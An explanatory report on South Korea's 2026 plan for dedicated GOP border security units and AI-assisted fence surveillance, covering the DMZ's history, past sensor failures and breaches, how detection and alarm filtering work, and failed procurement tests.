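# South Korea's plan for border security brigades and AI-based surveillance

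## The inter-Korean border and how it is guarded

On 19 October 2026, the South Korean Army told the defence committee of the National Assembly that it will create units whose only task is to guard the land border with North Korea. It also plans to shift from manpower to surveillance based on artificial intelligence (AI). *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) describes the plan in the context of shrinking troop numbers and gives October 2027 as the date for the first units.

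The border is a ceasefire line. On 27 July 1953, the United Nations Command (UNC), the US-led force that fought on the South's side in the Korean War, signed an armistice with the North Korean and Chinese militaries. No peace treaty followed, so the two Koreas are technically still at war, as The Korea Times (2026) noted.

### The ground from north to south

The northernmost feature is the Military Demarcation Line (MDL), which follows the front where the fighting stopped. Neither side may cross it. Signposts mark the line, but many have rusted or disappeared, so a soldier in thick brush can have trouble telling where it runs.

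Paragraph 1 of the armistice obliged both sides to pull back two kilometres from the Military Demarcation Line (MDL) (copy at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library). The strip between them is the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ). Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military, describes it as 160 miles long and about 2½ miles wide, or roughly 250 kilometres by four. Some measurements of its length are a dozen kilometres shorter. The DMZ crosses the peninsula from the Han River estuary in the west to the east coast, and much of its eastern half is steep mountain.

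The DMZ is meant to keep the two armies apart. The Korea Times (2026) describes it as a buffer that restricts troops and heavy weapons. But it has never been empty, and from 1963 both sides raced to build guard posts (GPs) inside it, small fortified positions, usually a bunker with a handful of soldiers, from which each side could watch the other at close range. The South Korean GPs are the Army's most forward positions on the border. Soldiers there watch for movement near the MDL so they can report it early, and foot patrols cover the ground between the posts.

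The general outpost (GOP) line, where most of the guarding happens, runs along the southern edge of the DMZ. It is a high steel fence topped with barbed wire, with sentry posts, lamps and a patrol path on the southern side. Cameras and sensors now cover it too. A GP, by contrast, is a post inside the DMZ. Anyone coming south on foot has to get over, under or through the GOP fence, so it is the natural place to detect people.

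The military controls access to the farmland, forest and a few villages south of the fence. The controlled area begins at the civilian control line, which the Army may draw up to ten kilometres south of the MDL. Farmers and residents use permits to pass its checkpoints. The restriction helps the guards because a stranger walking there at night stands out more than he would in an ordinary town.

The Army's main combat units, which are there to stop an invasion, are behind the GOP line in what the Army calls the forward edge of the battle area. The troops on the fence could not stop an invasion and are not expected to. In an attack, the fence would provide warning and perhaps a little delay. The guard force numbers about 22,000, which the defence ministry wants to cut to 6,000 by 2040. Even 22,000 soldiers over 250 kilometres is fewer than 90 per kilometre, including those who are asleep, on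 leave, cooking or driving.

### Brigades, divisions and the rotation

The central question in the October 2026 plan is which level of the Army guards the border. A company has about a hundred soldiers, and a battalion has several companies. A brigade has several battalions, with two or three thousand people in all. A front-line infantry division has three infantry brigades plus artillery and support, around ten thousand soldiers in total, and a corps commands several divisions across a wide stretch of the front.

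Each front-line division currently guards its own sector of the GOP line, and its brigades take turns on duty. In 2021, Yang's *Can the Military Remodel the 22nd Division?* described divisional sectors 25 to 40 kilometres wide, with two brigades on guard and the third in reserve. Each brigade on guard therefore watched roughly 12 to 20 kilometres, and only the reserve brigade was free to train for the division's wartime mission.

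The 22nd Infantry Division, at the eastern end of the line, was under greater strain. It held 30 kilometres of land front and 70 kilometres of coast, and according to Yang it was the only division in the Army responsible for both. All three of its brigades were on guard duty, with none in reserve. The division had also lost about 1,000 personnel in cuts made without regard to its unusually long sector. It is one of the two divisions that will get the new units first.

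Rotation spreads a tiring, monotonous duty around and gives every brigade some knowledge of the ground it would have to defend. But a brigade coming up from the rear has to learn its stretch of fence from scratch, including which gully floods and which camera faces the sun, and then hand it over again. According to Hwang, the Army argues that permanent guard units would let combat units concentrate on training and readiness. The plan would start with a GOP security group in each division and later put a GOP security brigade under each corps.

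Most of the soldiers in these units are conscripts. South Korea requires able-bodied men to serve, normally in their late teens or twenties, and an Army conscript serves 18 months. Women may volunteer, and professional officers and sergeants run the units. A conscript who reaches the GOP line after basic training has perhaps a little over a year left, so the conscripts who know a sector best are close to discharge. The system also depends on a steady supply of young men, which is shrinking. Stars and Stripes put the active-duty force at about 560,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025.

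### One sector through a day and a night

A company on the GOP line typically guards a few kilometres of fence. After dawn a patrol walks it, looking for cut mesh, footprints, and places where rain has washed the soil out from under the wire. The company needs relatively few sentries during the day, because people and cameras can both see a long way in good light. The work is heavier from dusk until morning, when soldiers staff the posts and patrol the path in shifts. Fog is common in the area, and winter nights are very cold.

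Other soldiers monitor the fence from indoor control rooms, using an electronic guard system of cameras and fence sensors that the Army calls "scientific". If something pulls or cuts the fence, a sensor sets off an alarm and shows the operator which section it came from. The operator points a camera there and has to decide what caused it. Very often it was a deer, a branch or the wind, so the operator records a false alarm and goes back to watching the screens.

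If he cannot rule out a person, he calls the reaction team, a small armed group on standby. The team drives or runs to the spot, examines the fence and the ground on both sides, and reports. The company informs the battalion, and the alert can then go up to brigade, division and corps. If the team finds a hole or tracks, the commander sends more troops to block the roads and valleys leading south and to search the area in between. Speed matters because someone with an hour's start may be several kilometres away, and the search area grows with the square of that distance.

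Much depends on how the operator interprets the picture. Yang gives an example from February 2021, when a North Korean man swam ashore in the 22nd Division's sector. The equipment worked, and the alarm in the control room sounded twice, but the soldier at the monitors took it for a false alarm with a natural cause. Critics at the time concluded that discipline mattered more than better devices. Another possible explanation is that even a disciplined operator who has correctly dismissed hundreds of alarms will eventually dismiss a real one.

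Discipline among front-line units is not guaranteed. In July 2026 the military announced an inspection of its front-line corps after a post was found operating without live ammunition (The Korea Times, *Military to inspect front-line Army corps after post found operating without live ammunition*, 2026). A reaction team without ammunition is of little use against an armed infiltrator.

### What the guards are looking for

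Armed infiltration shaped today's border. Between 1966 and 1969, clashes along the DMZ killed 299 South Korean, 81 American and 397 North Korean soldiers. In January 1968, North Korean commandos crossed the border and headed for the presidential residence in Seoul to kill President Park Chung Hee. From 1974 onwards, the South discovered four tunnels under the DMZ that would let infiltrators bypass a fence.

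A guard is now more likely to meet a defector. Few North Koreans escape across the DMZ, because North Korea has fenced and mined it and most who leave go through China. Their crossings still test the guard, because a soldier could use the same route that lets an unarmed civilian through unnoticed. Guards also have to watch for people crossing into the North.

North Korean soldiers have been building fences and repairing roads near the MDL, in places only 80 to 90 metres from it, according to the South Korean defence ministry. Soldiers working that close can cross the line by mistake. South Korean forces usually respond with a loudspeaker warning and then warning shots. Judging where the soldiers are and what they intend is harder for guards than seeing them, and a wrong judgement could start a firefight. In late 2025 the South Korean military revised its rules for the land border to make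 accidental clashes less likely. Lokmat Times (2025) reported the UNC's pointed reply that the MDL was under its authority.

Sensors that detect someone touching a wire cannot detect a small drone flying overhead, so drones require separate air surveillance. In December 2022, North Korean drones entered the South's airspace, and the South sent its own drones into the North in response. The UNC investigated both incursions. Asia Economy's *UN Command* reported that the UNC found South Korea had complied with the armistice in trying to bring down the North's drones but had violated it by sending its own across the border. South Korea's defence ministry called its flights self-defence.

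### Why the UN Command has a say

South Korean soldiers do nearly all the guarding, but the UNC administers the southern half of the DMZ. Paragraph 10 of the armistice makes the UNC commander responsible for "civil administration and relief" there. Paragraph 9 bars soldiers and civilians from entering the zone unless they are engaged in that administration or the Military Armistice Commission has specifically authorised them. The UNC runs its side of the commission. According to *UNC Statement on UNCMAC authorities and procedures* (Croizer, 2025), it reviews each request to enter and considers whether the movement could look provocative or put people in danger. It leaves policing, medical evacuation and similar tasks mainly to South Korean Army units.

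Paragraph 10 of the armistice agreement, which Korean War Educator reproduces, allows each side at most 1,000 people in the DMZ at a time for civil administration and relief. The commission decides how many civil police there may be and what arms they carry, and nobody else may carry arms without its specific permission. South Korean soldiers on duty inside the zone therefore wear military police armbands, although most of them are infantry. The UNC has one unit of its own permanently inside the DMZ, a combined battalion with South Korean troops. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the battalion secures the Joint Security Area, where the two sides stand face to face, and protects Daeseong-dong, the only South Korean village in the zone.

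The UNC seldom refuses entry to the DMZ. In U.S. Forces Korea's *UNC Maintains Access and Control of the DMZ* (2019), the command reported about 2,200 requests over the preceding year and an approval rate above 93%. Many in Seoul object to having to ask at all. A bill proposed in August 2025 would open the DMZ to non-military visitors for peaceful purposes, and the UNC has warned that it could undermine the armistice. The defence ministry has gone further and argued for placing parts of the zone under South Korean military control. The UNC replied in June 2026 that jurisdiction rests with its commander (Yang, *UNC and Defense Ministry in Continued Dispute*). In the same exchange, the two disagreed about the North's new fences. The ministry called them a clear violation of the armistice, while the UNC considered them permissible as long as they stayed north of the MDL and pointed out that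 the South had more than 36 construction and clearing projects of its own under way in the DMZ.

The fence is therefore an administrative boundary for the Army as well as a physical one. The Army can reorganise the troops on the GOP line, outside the DMZ, on its own authority, but soldiers and work crews need the UNC's authorisation to go to a guard post north of the fence. The UNC had also faced controversy over a "security brigade" of its own, unrelated to the Army's planned GOP brigades. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said on 14 August 2026 that the two sides had agreed not to go ahead with it, according to 오 (2026), in *안규백 장관 "유엔사 경비여단 창설 안 한다"…유엔사는 "기존 자원 내부 재편"*. The UNC described the matter as an internal reorganisation of existing resources.

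## Cameras and fence sensors before AI, to 2021

The Army decided to put sensors on the GOP fence after a civilian crossed to the North in 2004 and a North Korean soldier defected in 2005. *An Exploratory Study on the Success Factors of the GOP Scientific Guard* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an urgent project meant to save troops and give the guard units time to train. The first plan was to equip the whole line between 2007 and 2011 for about 100 billion won, then a little over 100 million US dollars.

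Installation took about five years longer than planned. Evaluators rated the equipment unfit for combat use after a pilot in 2006 and 2007, and again in 2012 after the first round of the main project. Most of the fence got its cameras and sensors only in 2015 and 2016.

The project went ahead despite the failed tests. Yang, in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, named the contractors as Samsung's security firm S1 for the western and central front and the SK group for the east. None of them met the requirements, which the military then relaxed considerably. Yang's interpretation, as a reporter, was that commanders wanted the installation on their record. The looser standard helps to explain the trouble that followed. Meanwhile, the defence ministry promoted the system as a way to hold the front line with fewer soldiers.

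### From the wire to the screen

A mesh of optical fibre carries light along the fence. Cutting a strand stops the light, and weight that bends or squeezes the strand lets less through. A separate part is meant to detect climbers. According to Aju News, weight on the fence makes a screw press on the fibre, and the weakened signal should set off the alarm.

The cameras have their own alarm, software that compares frames and flags whatever has moved. Lee, Shin and colleagues reported in *Efficacy analysis for the AI-based Scientific Border Security System based on Radar* (2023) that this function was so unreliable that operators checked the picture themselves every time. Other cameras cover the gates and floodgates, and thermal observation devices pick up body heat in the dark.

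The fibre measures force and the cameras measure change, so neither can tell a person from a deer. Someone still has to look, which is a large part of why the system reduced the need for soldiers so little. Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, most of them serving Army officers, wrote in *A Development Direction for Scientific Guard Systems* (2023) that soldiers who used to stand at a post with a rifle now sat in front of a monitor. Others moved to reaction teams or looked after the equipment. The sentry posts needed fewer soldiers, but the guard units stayed almost the same size.

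Commanders and staff officers took a more favourable view of the system in a 2020 survey that Kim and colleagues summarise, rating it effective, particularly in reducing the number of troops on guard. Kim and colleagues objected that the survey never defined its terms, so the respondents may have been rating different things. The survey result is compatible with Kwon and colleagues' finding if the officers were thinking of sentries and Kwon and colleagues were counting everyone. Kwon and colleagues also accept that the system made guard duty much less tiring.

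### False alarms and faults

Even a landing bird can set off the alarm. Yang blamed the false alarms partly on the depth of the detection zone, which is about 50 metres on the central and western front and 30 metres on the eastern front. Civilian airports set theirs to a few metres. A deeper zone gives more warning but also picks up more branches and deer.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's top operational command, studied the alarms from February to June 2020. They found that a false alarm sounded on average every four and a half minutes at each GOP company outpost, or 320 times a day. According to Yang, the Joint Chiefs wanted to justify buying a successor system, so they had a reason to show the old one at its worst. But Kwon and colleagues describe the same problem in the control room, where some operators turned down the alarm and others stopped reacting to it.

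Real crossings are extremely rare by comparison. Kwon and colleagues counted 17 defections across the land border and two crossings to the North since 2012, fewer than two a year along the entire line. Most conscripts will never see one. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would almost always be right, and he would not learn from his daily work that he was doing the job badly.

The Army's own figures on faults are harder to interpret.

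| Period | What was counted | Number | Daily average | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | Faults and malfunctions | 5,225 | About 5 | Kwon and colleagues |
| September 2015 to August 2020 | Malfunctions and errors | 2,749 | 1.5 | Yang |
| 2017 to June 2022 | Faults | 811 | 0.4 | Kwon and colleagues |
| 2017 to June 2022 | Alarm malfunctions and errors | 12,190 | About 6 | Kwon and colleagues |

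These numbers cannot all describe the same thing. The 5,225 faults in three years are nearly twice the total for a five-year period that includes those three years. The 12,190 alarm errors average about six a day for the whole border, compared with 320 a day for a single company in the Joint Chiefs' study. The Army probably logged technical malfunctions but not alarms set off by deer or wind. Kwon and colleagues concluded from the 2018 and 2022 reports that the system had not improved much over time, but the definitions are too unsettled for the figures to show a trend in either direction. Depending on the figure used, something on the line broke down anywhere from once every few days to several times a day.

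When a camera fails or a strand of fibre breaks, soldiers have to go back to the posts to cover the gap. Heavy rain in August 2020 opened much bigger gaps. It knocked over or cut 15.9 kilometres of the sensor fence, about 6% of the line, and the Army had restored only 1.7 kilometres by October, according to Army data reported in Yang's *Over 16km of Forward Fence Washed Away Due to Heavy Rainfall*. The Army planned to fill the gaps with barbed wire, thermal devices and extra guards.

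Even when cameras work properly, fog obscures their view, as do leaves from spring to autumn. A sentry can't see through fog either, but he can hear someone at the fence. Lee and colleagues could not test the old system directly, so they roughly estimated its performance by switching off the radar on a newer system and searching with only its thermal camera. In natural fog with visibility of 60 to 70 metres, the camera detected a moving man in 89% of attempts at 80 metres, 25% at 100 metres and none at 110 metres. The front-line area where the Army was trying out the newer system had fog on nine or ten days a month, and on 16 days or more in the summer months.

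### The barracks door and the loose screw

The 22nd Infantry Division has had the most public failures. On the night of 2 October 2012, a North Korean soldier got through the North's fences and climbed the South's four-metre fence. He then knocked on the door of a barracks ten metres away, according to Tokyo Weekender, which drew on a South Korean newspaper. The military at first said, falsely, that its cameras had spotted him and soldiers had guided him to safety. Inspectors found that he had knocked and the soldiers had answered, according to Naharnet's *S. Korean Army under Probe for Failed Border Watch*.

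The full electronic system was still about three years away, so the 2012 case mostly shows the weakness of the arrangement that the system was meant to replace. Afterwards the military promised to adjust its surveillance equipment and add more to reduce the blind spots near the fence.

The new sensors were in place by 3 November 2020, when a North Korean former gymnast weighing about 50 kilograms climbed over the fence in the same division's sector without setting off an alarm. The Joint Chiefs found a loose screw in the upper part of the sensor. They also suggested that he had balanced on one of the steel posts, so that the sensors registered little weight, according to *S. Korean military finds vulnerabilities in inter-Korean border surveillance system*. If so, a working sensor might have missed him too. But BBC's *North Korea defectors* reported that inspectors found the fence pressed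 down, which should have been enough to set off a working sensor.

This was an equipment failure that people had allowed to happen. Yang reported in *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* that nobody had inspected the system since its completion in 2015 or 2016. A loose screw goes unnoticed until someone tests the sensor or climbs the fence. The military responded by promising to check every sensor on the border.

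The soldiers on watch did better than the fence and saw the man through thermal equipment, but troops went out late, and the Joint Chiefs sent an inspection team to find out why, according to Asia Economy's *Deployment of Inspection Team Related to Vietnam on the Eastern Front*. He was caught 14 hours after the crossing.

### The swimmer and the 2021 inspection

The man who swam ashore on 16 February 2021 avoided the sensors on the fence by crawling through a drain beneath it. Four coastal cameras picked him up five times between 1:05 and 1:38 a.m., and the system sounded two alarms, but nobody acted on them. Shortly after 4:12, cameras on a military unit's fence recorded him three more times without raising an alarm. Soldiers finally noticed him at 4:16 on the cameras of a checkpoint on the civilian control line. They took another half hour to report him, and troops caught him at 7:27.

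Published accounts of the two early alarms differ. According to Yang, the operator judged them to be false. *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer* (Han and Lee, 2021) reported that soldiers missed them because they were busy with other tasks. A clearer picture and fewer false alarms would help an operator who misjudged the alarms, but soldiers who were too busy to notice them would need fewer tasks. The Joint Chiefs blamed the soldiers for failing to follow procedure, which is consistent with either account.

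After a defector returned to the North through a drain on the western border in July 2020, the authorities ordered every border unit to check its drains by August. The 22nd Division did not do so. The drain the swimmer used was one of three missing from its list, and the barrier inside had corroded. A source at the Joint Chiefs told Han and Lee that soldiers did not patrol there because there might be landmines. A former member of the military who knew the area said there were no undiscovered mines and called the explanation an admission of negligence.

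This kind of lapse is more likely when a division guards both a coast and a land front with every brigade already on duty, because an order to inspect every drain falls on units that are already guarding something else. The division was due to receive reinforcements, but it would also have more coast to guard because the neighbouring 23rd Division was about to disband. A defence ministry official told Yang (2021) that the reserve battalion would grow from about 40 people to about 500.

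The Defence Integrated Inspection Team examined the division in March 2021 and found frequent false alarms, which it attributed to ageing equipment. The ministry responded with an AI upgrade, starting with a pilot that year in the places where people had got through. Age can make sensors worse, but it only partly explains the false alarms. The equipment was about five years old, and its sensors had been unable to distinguish a person from an animal since the Army installed them.

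### The return crossing of January 2022

On 1 January 2022, a man crossed the division's fence toward North Korea. The military believes he was the gymnast who had come south in 2020. *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* (Shim, 2022) gives the Joint Chiefs' timeline. A camera near the civilian control line spotted him at 12:51 p.m., and the military broadcast a warning but did nothing more. He climbed the GOP fence at 6:36 p.m., and this time the alarm sounded.

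Six soldiers went to the spot, checked the fence for damage and reported nothing unusual. Three cameras had recorded the man five times, but the image was blurry and the operators missed him. Yang explains in *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea* that they missed him again on playback because the storage server's clock was about four minutes off, so they were watching the wrong part of the recording. Guidelines required staff to synchronise the clocks twice a day, but they had not done it properly. The head of the battalion's control room then closed the case without telling the battalion commander.

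The fence sensor worked, and the cameras partly worked, though a sharper picture might have helped soldiers spot the man at the first look. The later failures were mainly human: a clock was wrong, soldiers searched for fence damage that a careful climber might not leave, and they closed the case. At 9:17 p.m. a thermal device detected the man inside the DMZ, but the battalion commander assumed he was a defector coming south. By 10:49 he had crossed the MDL.

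He had passed close to a guard post that South Korea had emptied under its 2018 military agreement with the North. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* had said that overlapping cameras and thermal devices on nearby posts and the GOP fence would make up for such withdrawals. A thermal device did detect him there, but Yang pointed out in *Three Reasons Why the Eastern Front Could Be Breached Again* that the post no longer had troops to go after him, and he had an hour and a half to walk to the line.

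## How AI was added to border surveillance, 2021 to 2026

On 15 April 2021, two months after the swimmer came ashore, the defence ministry announced its AI pilot in the 22nd Infantry Division and planned to cover the whole division in 2022. According to Yang, the military promised that the new system would greatly reduce false alarms and improve accuracy by analysing and learning from data. The ministry also postponed the closure of the 8th Corps headquarters from December 2021 to mid-2023, partly to let the upgrade finish first.

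NK News' *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment* linked the announcement to how long troops took to catch the man. AI could have shortened only part of that delay. It might have raised alarms on the later cameras, but nobody acted on the two alarms that did sound.

The pilot's detection rate and false-alarm count do not appear to be public. Five years later, the Army's chief of staff said the Army had at first been unable to apply AI to the GOP system, which suggests that the pilot either fell short of expectations or stayed small.

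### The plans of 2022

On 22 February 2022, seven weeks after a man climbed the fence on his way north, the defence and science ministries agreed to add more kinds of sensor. The defence ministry would install radar and sound sensors in one front-line division and then extend them along the line, Aju Daily reported. The science ministry would develop lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, and software to analyse the data.

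A new government took office that May and included the border in a much larger scheme. The defence ministry's plan, *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*, set out three stages for military AI.

| Stage | Period | What the AI does | Where the ministry would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial autonomy | To 2023 | Recognises | Surveillance, including the guarding of the GOP line and the coast |
| Semi-autonomy | To 2027 | Recognises and judges | Combat systems, such as unmanned combat vehicles and boats |
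| Full autonomy | From 2028 | Recognises, judges and decides | Command and control |

The ministry said it ordered the stages by how mature the technology was. Starting with surveillance is also sensible for safety, because a soldier can look at the same picture as the software and overrule it. But the later stages depend on the first, since a command system that acts on what the surveillance software has recognised will repeat that software's mistakes.

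*Defense Innovation 4.0*, the Ministry of National Defense's English outline, went further. It listed the "demonstration and expansion of unmanned GOP security system" among its tasks and described a progression for unmanned forces in general from remote control to full automation. The target date for AI on the GOP line was 2023, but the military was still testing bidders' equipment in 2025.

### From sensor to alert

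Surveillance systems of this kind work in much the same way, whoever makes them. A day camera gives the most detail but needs light. A thermal camera works in the dark, because it records heat, though its picture is usually much coarser. Take a day camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of ten degrees. At 500 metres the picture spans about 87 metres of ground, so a man half a metre wide fills 11 pixels. A thermal camera with 640 pixels and the same angle puts him on fewer than four. (These are common sizes and not the Army's specification.)

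Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. Movement towards or away from the radar changes the echo's frequency, which distinguishes a walker from the hillside behind him. At a wavelength of three centimetres, a man walking straight at the radar at 1.5 metres per second shifts the frequency by 100 hertz. Someone crawling at a tenth of that speed shifts it by 10 hertz, as a swaying branch can, and someone moving across the beam hardly shifts it at all. The fence sensors cover a much narrower strip, but they react to a person's weight in any light.

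Detection software searches all this data for anything that might matter. The simplest kind keeps a running average of the camera picture, subtracts it from each new frame and groups the changed pixels into blobs. It discards blobs below a set size or duration, such as a single leaf. If a man lies still for long enough, he becomes part of the average and the software stops detecting him. Newer detectors use a neural network, a program trained on many labelled examples, which can find a human shape in a single frame whether or not the person is moving.

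A classifier then scores the cut-out picture of each candidate for every category on a fixed list, such as person, animal, vehicle or nothing of interest. Engineers choose the score at which "person" raises an alert. Lowering it helps the software detect people half hidden by a bush, but also causes more false alerts from deer. A better classifier eases this tradeoff but does not eliminate it. The fixed list is also a problem because the classifier has to fit everything into its categories, including cases the engineers did not anticipate, such as a man crawling under a blanket.

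Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next by estimating speed and direction, predicting the next position and checking whether the next detection falls nearby. A track that lasts ten seconds at walking pace is much better evidence than a detection in a single frame, so this step can remove many false alarms by itself.

Following someone from one camera to another is harder. The software has to convert the person's position in the picture into a position on the ground, which requires each camera's exact location and angle, a model of the terrain and synchronised clocks. In January 2022 a clock error of about four minutes misled the soldiers who searched the recordings. For someone walking at one metre per second, the same error would shift the position where the software expects the next camera to pick them up by about 240 metres.

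The alert reaches the control room as a short clip that shows the suspect shape in a box, with a label and its location on a map. The operator watches the clip and decides whether to call the reaction team, as operators do now.

Sending the video requires a good network. In *TVWS 기반 과학화경계시스템 구축방안 연구*, Shin, Baik and Kim (2023) judged that the Army's tactical communications network had too little bandwidth for video, as well as security limits and dead spots. They proposed a wireless network on unused television frequencies, which they expected to be cheaper and more flexible than the existing guard system's cables. Running the classifier next to the camera would also help, because only clips that appear to show people would need to be sent.

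A separate project covers the response to an alert. The company MakinaRocks won a contract of about 4.4 billion won to build a decision-support system for GOP operations by October 2028, according to Venture Square's *마키나락스, 국방 특화 AI 플랫폼 기반 지능형 GOP 작전지원체계 사업 수주*. Staff currently check manually which troops and equipment are available, then work out what to do. The new software would combine camera footage, radio traffic and written reports, and suggest a response to the commander. It is meant to address a weakness seen in several of the breaches, in which the equipment detected the man but troops went out late or not at all.

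### Training without intruders

A classifier needs many labelled pictures in every category. Plenty of pictures from the border show deer, but hardly any show intruders, and the only remaining record of some crossings may be a thermal clip of a blurred figure.

Developers usually make up for the shortage with artificial images and staged intrusions, in which soldiers walk, run and crawl past the cameras. Both are useful but can mislead. Soldiers in a trial wear similar clothes, start where an officer tells them to and are in no danger of being shot. The network may therefore learn to respond to the uniform or the route instead of the human shape. Careless testing can hide this problem. If developers take training and test images from the same recording, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a high score does not show how well the software will work on another night.

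Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Border footage reveals where the posts and blind spots are, so the military can't simply hand it to companies. The ministry's 2022 plan budgeted 30 billion won for a defence AI platform in 2024. 강 (2026), in *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수*, reported that in July 2026 the ministry published the preliminary specification for an upgrade that would let developers train and run AI on data classified as military secrets. The upgrade had a budget of about 21.4 billion won and would take about 15 months from the signing of the contract. On that schedule, the upgraded platform will not be ready when the first GOP security groups start work on 1 October 2027.

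Training also continues after installation, because trees grow, the Army replaces cameras, and a classifier that worked well in its first year can get worse without anyone noticing. In *AI 적용 체계 데이터 품질 점검 및 운용유지단계 모니터링 실증 연구*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), from the state agency that checks the quality of military equipment, called for inspections of the training data and continued monitoring of AI systems in service. On the fence, someone would have to review a sample of what the filter discarded. False alerts appear on a screen and are easy to count, but soldiers would not know that the filter had discarded a real person unless they found him some other way.

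### Fog, snow, leaves and camouflage

Fog scatters visible light, and dense fog also weakens heat radiation. In the fog experiment by Lee, Shin and colleagues, the man was no longer visible in the thermal image at 110 metres, so a better classifier would not have helped. Radar waves pass through fog with little loss, which is a strong reason for adding radar. But a radar echo gives the operator a target's position and speed without showing a face or clothing. If fog blocks the view of the camera beside the radar, the operator can't check an alert without sending soldiers.

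A warm body stands out against frozen ground in a thermal image, and footprints in snow last until the next snowfall. But falling snow clutters the image, and snow that freezes onto the fence can press on the fibre. On a hot afternoon, people are harder to pick out with a thermal camera because rocks and soil may be about as warm as they are. Foliage also changes with the seasons, so if engineers trained a classifier mostly on winter images, the images it processed in June would look quite different.

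Unlike bad weather, camouflage is a deliberate attempt to avoid detection. An insulating blanket holds in body heat, and slow crawling weakens the radar signal. An intruder who knows the area can also wait for fog, and will look for whatever combination the sensors handle worst. A detection rate from trials with soldiers walking upright on ordinary nights therefore probably overstates how well the system would detect a trained infiltrator, though it may be a fair guide to how well it would detect a defector who is only trying to get across.

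### A worked example of false alarms

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any system of this type. Suppose the border has 1,000 cameras and each gives one false alarm a day. A filter that removes 99% of false alarms would cut the total from 1,000 a day to ten. With 80 company control rooms, each room would go from about 12 false alarms a day to one every eight days.

The filter also removes some real intruders. If the sensors pick up 95% of intruders and the filter passes 95% of those, about 90% reach the operator as alerts (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). With two crossings a year, the control rooms would receive an average of 1.8 real alerts and 3,650 false ones annually, or roughly one real alert in 2,000. The equipment would miss someone about once every five years.

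If the operator then wrongly dismisses one real alert in ten, the share of crossings that leads to a response falls to 81%, and the guard misses a crossing about once every three years.

Even so, the filter is probably worth having. Without it, the operator would receive alarms for 95% of intruders, but also about 190,000 false alarms for each real one. An operator under that load might well dismiss half of the real alarms, and then fewer than 48% of crossings would lead to a response. The filter removes about 5% of the real alarms, so it leads to more responses overall if it makes operators slightly more likely to act on the rest.

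Even with ten alerts a day, keeping operators attentive would be a problem. A conscript who spent a year in one of these control rooms, on duty a third of the time, would handle about 15 alerts, and the chance that any of them was a real intruder would be below 1%. He would have less reason to be tired of alarms than the operators of 2020, but just as little experience of real ones. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. The Army could do the same with recordings of staged crossings.

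Multiplying the two rates assumes that the sensor and the filter fail independently, but in practice bad conditions on a given night degrade both. In a chain like this one, shared failures slightly raise the average detection rate, up to 95% if both fail on exactly the same people, but they concentrate the misses on the nights when someone would choose to cross. Shared failures do more harm when one sensor backs up another. Two sensors that each miss 5% of intruders would together miss one in 400 if they failed independently. If both miss the same 5%, the second sensor adds false alarms and catches no one the first missed. This favours pairing a thermal camera with radar over buying two thermal cameras.

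### The failed tests of 2025 and 2026

The AI upgrade for the whole GOP line has no supplier. The 465.1 billion won project would replace practically all of the existing system, at more than four times the original budget for the first sensors. *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려…51억만 사실상 '올스톱'* (전, 2026) reports that the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), which buys the military's equipment, planned to test the bidders' systems from June to November 2025 and choose a winner in December. Three companies passed the first review, but all three failed to meet the requirements in a field test in the 9th Division's area. DAPA invited bids again in March 2026. Two companies took part, and both exceeded the permitted number of false alarms. The article doesn't name any of the companies or give the number of alarms.

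The limit was an average of five false alarms a month for every 500 metres of the detection system. A company with three kilometres of fence would get up to 30 a month, or one a day, which looks like a large improvement on the 320 a day that the Joint Chiefs found at a company outpost in 2020. The whole 250-kilometre line would get up to about 80 a day.

The two figures measure different things, though. DAPA classes an alarm set off by an animal, wind or rain as "unnecessary" rather than false, reasoning that the system has reacted correctly to its surroundings. Only alarms caused by a malfunction count against bidders.

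This definition weakens the test where it matters most for the troop cuts. The military's idea was that AI would tell people from animals, which would reduce false alarms and let the Army manage with far fewer guards. But a system could stay within the limit and still sound an alarm for every deer. Passing the test would therefore not have shown that the idea works, unless some other requirement covers animals, and 전 mentions none.

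For the same reason, the failures are weak evidence against AI image recognition. The alarms that made the bids fail had no outside cause, which suggests a problem with the sensors or with how the companies had put the systems together. The failures do show that the equipment was not ready, even on generous terms.

Critics also objected that a test from June to November would not check how the system worked in the field in deep cold and snow. The 9th Division is also near the western end of the front, far from the mountains in the east.

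To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of intruders, testers need about 60 crossings in a row without a miss. They would have to stage these crossings, because waiting for 60 real ones would take more than thirty years. They would also have to repeat the test in fog, in snow and with people who crawl, because a system with a good average can still perform very badly in one condition.

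DAPA intends to review whether the requirements or the test conditions were too strict, since every bidder had failed the same standard two years running. The National Assembly's defence committee voted on 16 November 2026 to cut the project's 2027 budget from 50 billion won to about 5.1 billion. It also told DAPA to rewrite the requirements to fit actual field conditions and to run the next tender fairly and openly.

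Yang reported that the military had also relaxed the requirements for the first system, and guards then dealt with the results for a decade. A looser limit on malfunctions would allow a contract to be signed sooner, but it would also give operators more alarms, in addition to those caused by deer and wind, which DAPA already excludes.

The committee's cut still had to pass the budget committee and a vote of the full Assembly, due by 2 December. The project had already lost 30 billion won in July 2025 because of testing delays. 전 reported that the new equipment was expected to enter service at least a year late. 5.1 billion won is too little to begin the main work in 2027.

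There are very few published figures on how well the AI equipment performs. Lee, Shin and colleagues measured how far away the sensors can detect a man. Their results are useful but don't cover how often a classifier mistakes a deer for a man, and there seems to be no public figure from the border for that error.

### The two-division deployment and the Army chief's claim

On 29 April 2026, a month after DAPA's second call for bids, Army Chief of Staff Kim Kyuha told reporters that technology had improved and that AI was now going to two divisions. He said that once it was in place, it could "instantly distinguish between friendly and enemy forces". Asia Economy's *Army to Equip Soldiers with Drones Like Rifles* reports the remark but does not name the divisions or include any test data.

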